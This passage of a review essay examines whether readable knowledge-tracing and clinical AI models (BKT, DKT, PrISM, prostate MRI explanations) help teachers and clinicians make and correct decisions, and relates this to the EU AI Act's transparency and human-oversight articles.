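κ(1 − p)

where p is the student's chance of success on that skill, and κ is 1 after a success and 0.5 after a failure. These students never forgot anything, and they learned even from failing.

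Under these rules, it is best to start with task 4, although the student is very likely to fail it. If the ability curve has a slope of 1, a new student's chance on each of the two skills is σ(0 − 1), or 0.27, and the chance of passing the task is 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.07. The expected gain over both skills is 0.78, compared with 0.63 for task 3 and 0.46 for task 1 or 2.

The program always chose the task that the model predicted would teach the most. Students reached mastery after a median of 6 tasks with BKT or PFA, close to the best possible result of 5 or 6, and after a median of 14 with DKT. The program stopped before mastery in 24 per cent of DKT runs, which never happened with BKT or PFA. In most DKT runs it continued until it reached the limit of 30 tasks.

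The gap probably arose because BKT and PFA supply an ability estimate for each skill, from which the program can calculate how much a task should help. For DKT, Khalid and colleagues had to use changes in the predicted chances of success instead. Predictive accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because DKT predicted 72 per cent of answers correctly and BKT 70 per cent. The simulation therefore shows that an explicit ability estimate is useful to a program, but it can't show whether people benefit from reading one.

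### Twelve teachers making the same decisions

The 12 teachers worked at a university research institute and had at least six months' teaching experience. Each taught nine simulated students, three with each model, without knowing which model was running. Khalid and colleagues set the exercise in an invented subject, space travel for camels, so that nobody could draw on subject knowledge. The screen showed the student's past results, the skills each task trained, and the predicted chance of success on each task. For BKT and PFA, it also showed a graph of the student's estimated abilities.

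| | BKT | PFA | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tasks to mastery, program deciding | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Median tasks to mastery, teachers deciding | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Median tasks before the teacher stopped | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Runs that the teacher stopped before mastery | 16% | 5% | 3% |

With DKT the teachers did far better than the program, and with BKT slightly worse. They evidently relied on more than the model's advice.

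Students reached mastery faster with DKT than with BKT, and Khalid and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.047. But they used a one-sided test in the opposite direction to their hypothesis, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. There were also few early stops. Each model had 36 runs, so 16 per cent is about six runs and 3 per cent is one. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that a readable model makes teachers' decisions worse. It also gives evidence against a large benefit in this setting, but there was little room for one because teachers using DKT were already within two tasks of the optimum.

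The teachers still preferred the readable models. They rated the usability of BKT and PFA at about 60 out of 100, and DKT at about 50. On a two-part trust questionnaire, they scored PFA higher than DKT on both parts, and BKT higher than DKT on how well they understood the system. But only BKT and PFA came with a graph, so these ratings may reflect the graph rather than the model. Teachers might have trusted DKT just as much if the screen had shown a graph from a side read-out.

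### Why the graphs did not help

One of the three explanations Khalid and colleagues consider is that the graphs overloaded the teachers, who took slightly longer over each decision when they had a graph. Overload fits poorly with the higher usability ratings, and the typical decision took under 7.5 seconds with every model.

The teachers may instead have trusted the graphs too much. BKT's graph tended to overestimate mastery, and teachers using BKT were the most likely to stop too early. (If the program used the misprinted learning step, q + tq, that error alone would inflate the estimates whenever q was above 0.5.) Khalid and colleagues object that over-trust doesn't explain why DKT didn't mislead teachers too. But teachers rated their trust in DKT lower, so they probably relied more on their own judgement when using it.

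The third possibility is that teachers misread the graphs, though they may have read them correctly. With BKT and PFA they chose task 4 less often than with DKT, and they sometimes chose tasks 1 and 2, which train only one skill. A teacher who sees on a graph that one skill lags behind the other may have the pupil practise that skill separately, which is often sensible with a real pupil. A real pupil who failed task 4 repeatedly might give up, but the simulated student kept learning, so the experiment may have counted a reasonable response to the graph as a poor decision.

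Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that schoolteachers might behave differently from university staff, and that real teachers have much richer information about their pupils. This information matters particularly for oversight, because a teacher who has watched a pupil add fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators has reason to doubt a "proficient" label. The 12 teachers in the study had no such knowledge, and the screen gave them no way to correct an ability estimate. The study tested whether a readable estimate helps teachers choose tasks, but not whether it helps them notice and fix the model's mistakes.

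### Psychologists using a questionnaire network

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with clinicians who could compare a readable model with their own judgement. The model, PrISM, is a small neural network for a Danish online therapy clinic. It predicts which of four treatments a patient needs: for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

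PrISM's first layer combines a patient's answers to each questionnaire into a single score. The weights can't be negative, so the result resembles the totals that clinicians calculate by hand. The last step turns these scores, together with details such as the patient's background and previous diagnoses, into a probability for each treatment. Every input to this step has a familiar name, whereas TRACE's classifier also receives unnamed embeddings.

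Five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists tried PrISM on four invented patients. The explanations were most useful for a patient whose questionnaire totals were all low. PrISM predicted a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered "yes" to a question about having one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer until the explanation drew their attention to it. A clinician can benefit from this without trusting the model, because the answer is in the patient's record.

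Readable scores help only if somebody reads them. One psychologist expected to look just at the plot of treatment probabilities when screening, and to click further only if the result was unclear. This might work well most of the time in a busy clinic, but nobody would examine the scores behind a confident but wrong prediction.

The psychologists grew to trust PrISM largely because they agreed with it. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me." Kelly and colleagues had trained PrISM on treatments the clinic's psychologists had chosen, so some agreement was to be expected. That agreement shows that PrISM had learned the clinic's habits, but not that those habits lead to the right treatment. The same psychologist wondered whether they and PrISM might both be wrong.

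The psychologists formed these opinions without seeing PrISM's accuracy figures, which averaged 0.79 across the four treatments. They would let PrISM send clear cases to an interview, but one objected to letting it reject anybody. They also wanted it to consider suicide risk and what patients wrote in their own words, which PrISM never received. Kelly and colleagues did not compare the psychologists' decisions with and without the readable scores, so the interviews provide more evidence about whether psychologists trust PrISM than about how the scores affect their decisions.

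### Heat maps and concepts on prostate scans

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of image models. Most used heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced a prediction. Only six used explanations based on concepts, and only two used a concept bottleneck. The typical study had ten participants.

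Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one, but the original studies behind their main example, prostate MRI, support a weaker conclusion. Ud Din and colleagues report that radiologists rated heat maps poorly in every respect, while a study of concept explanations for the same kind of scan had positive results.

In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024) asked ten certified radiologists whether scans contained a lesion. Each radiologist judged 20 scans with a heat map and five without. Some maps improved detection, by up to 20 per cent in F1, and one made it worse. The best-rated map scored 4.0 out of 5 for helping radiologists understand the model's classification, a better rating than the paper's title suggests.

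The ratings were also an unreliable guide to usefulness. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, improved diagnoses but was rated the least useful. All these results are uncertain because the ten radiologists gave only 50 answers without a map. An earlier study by the same group, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in lesion detection.

*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on scans of 1,224 men to find lesions, classify them, and justify each classification with features from PI-RADS, the scoring system radiologists already use for prostate scans. On ambiguous lesions, those with a PI-RADS score of 3, the system raised non-experts' confidence from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5 and saved them 58 seconds. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that their accuracy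 rose by 18 per cent and their sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 38 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but only seven clinicians took part in Ud Din and colleagues' study. Experts judged 80 per cent of the explanations accurate, so about one in five gave a wrong or misleading justification. Readers who gain confidence from the explanations need to know about this error rate.

The two studies differ in several ways that make it hard to attribute the better result to the concepts. Gulum and colleagues showed their radiologists the model's heat map but not its answer. Hamm and colleagues compared reading with the whole system against reading without it, so the system's classification could have produced much of the gain. AI assistance in general also tends to help less experienced readers most. In a prostate MRI study reported by Consultant360, a medical news site, AI assistance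 raised AUC by 0.053 for non-experts and by 0.018 for experts.

Hamm and colleagues' system doesn't appear to be a concept bottleneck either. Ud Din and colleagues list it under both heat maps and a technique that estimates how much a concept influences a trained network. A radiologist who disagreed with one of its PI-RADS features could distrust the classification, but might not be able to change it by correcting the feature. A fair comparison would give the same radiologists the same predictions, explained with heat maps for some scans and concepts for others.

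### Accepting wrong advice

An explanation protects patients if it helps clinicians reject a bad prediction. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that measured this directly. Two reported that explanations made decisions safer, and two reported that they made decisions less safe. Of 33 studies of trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, but more trust is useful only when the model is right.

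Concept scores seem to have this problem too. In a study by Gallée and colleagues, six clinicians saw a model's attribute scores and similar example images, and their confidence rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to explanations, not how well a particular method works.

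More detailed explanations can also reduce accuracy. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast-cancer predictions, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate than with the simplest version. In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the model's prediction, and only to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31 per cent were wrong.

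Ud Din and colleagues also cite a study by Bergomi and colleagues in which ten clinicians followed the model's advice 86 per cent of the time. Their review describes this figure inconsistently, once as the rate for deliberately wrong predictions and once as the rate for predictions in general. The first would be alarming, but the second could be reasonable if the model was usually right.

The two studies with better results both made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed them the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases instead of a heat map. The studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, but encouraging comparison seems promising for concept models too. PrISM's screen lists the concepts that count against a prediction as prominently as those that support it, and other screens could do the same.

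In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians assessed explanations from a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will soon deteriorate. Some explanations listed how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. Others described changes to the patient's measurements that would lower the predicted risk, or gave an IF-THEN rule. The clinicians preferred the lists. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the lists 0.54 for increasing their trust, the descriptions of changes 0.37 and the rules 0.30.

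The lists of contributions also had the most influence on which measurements clinicians considered important, perhaps partly because they showed 5.6 measurements on average, while the other explanations showed 3.8. More importantly, the study could not detect over-trust. All five patients were invented cases that an expert had confirmed as looking high-risk, and the network rated them all as high-risk, so following its advice was reasonable every time. Brown and colleagues suggest that explanations can improve decisions, but they measured changes of opinion without measuring whether the new opinions were better.

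### Corrections and patient outcomes

No trial seems to have measured patient outcomes after clinicians corrected a model's concepts. In the experiments with knee x-rays and bird photographs, programs made the corrections.

The most relevant study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues is by Bashir and colleagues, who tested a fetal ultrasound model, one of the review's two concept bottlenecks, with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. Clinicians found the model's explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. This is valuable evidence from real clinics, but it only measures how useful clinicians judged the explanations to be. Ud Din and colleagues report that studies of imaging explanations hardly ever measure patient outcomes, and they found no randomised controlled trials.

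*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 26 that concerned treatment decisions, four measured patient outcomes. One of these four was a randomised trial of a support system for asthma care, which recorded how often patients' asthma flared up. A trial of concept corrections could use the same approach, with some clinicians able to edit the concepts and others seeing only the prediction.

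### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate students' learning outcomes, even if the results are used only to guide their learning. A school tutoring system that uses knowledge tracing to decide when a pupil moves on to decimals appears to qualify. Medical software is high-risk if medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software.

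The Act originally applied the high-risk requirements to education from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the requirements do not yet apply to either.

Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks.

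Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Strong and colleagues summarise the article's aim as effective monitoring and intervention. Under Article 26, a school or hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

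Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, such as education and emergency triage, but not a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

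The Act doesn't require a concept layer or any other particular design. A readable layer could help with transparency, but it would not meet these duties by itself, and the instructions would also have to explain how to read the scores. For example, teachers would need to know that a pupil's ability scores on two questions are not comparable in Deep-IRT, and that a score near 0.5 in NeuralCD may mean the pupil has never answered a question on that skill.

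Teachers can also override a decision without a readable layer. They can reject the label "proficient" from an ordinary DKT system if the dashboard has a button for it and the school allows it. A readable layer can help them judge when to press the button, but the studies of wrong advice give reason to doubt that this happens automatically. A developer who relies on concept scores for oversight should therefore test them with deliberately wrong predictions. The button is also of little use to teachers who have no time to check the label.

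Borrowed structure probably helps most with the right to an explanation, if the decision depends on that structure. Suppose a college rejects an applicant because their BKT mastery estimate was 0.60 and the threshold was 0.95. The college can state both numbers and list the answers that produced the estimate, and the applicant can dispute any of them. If the college instead used RegKT's predictions and gave the applicant's ability score as the reason, the explanation would be inaccurate, because those predictions don't use the score.
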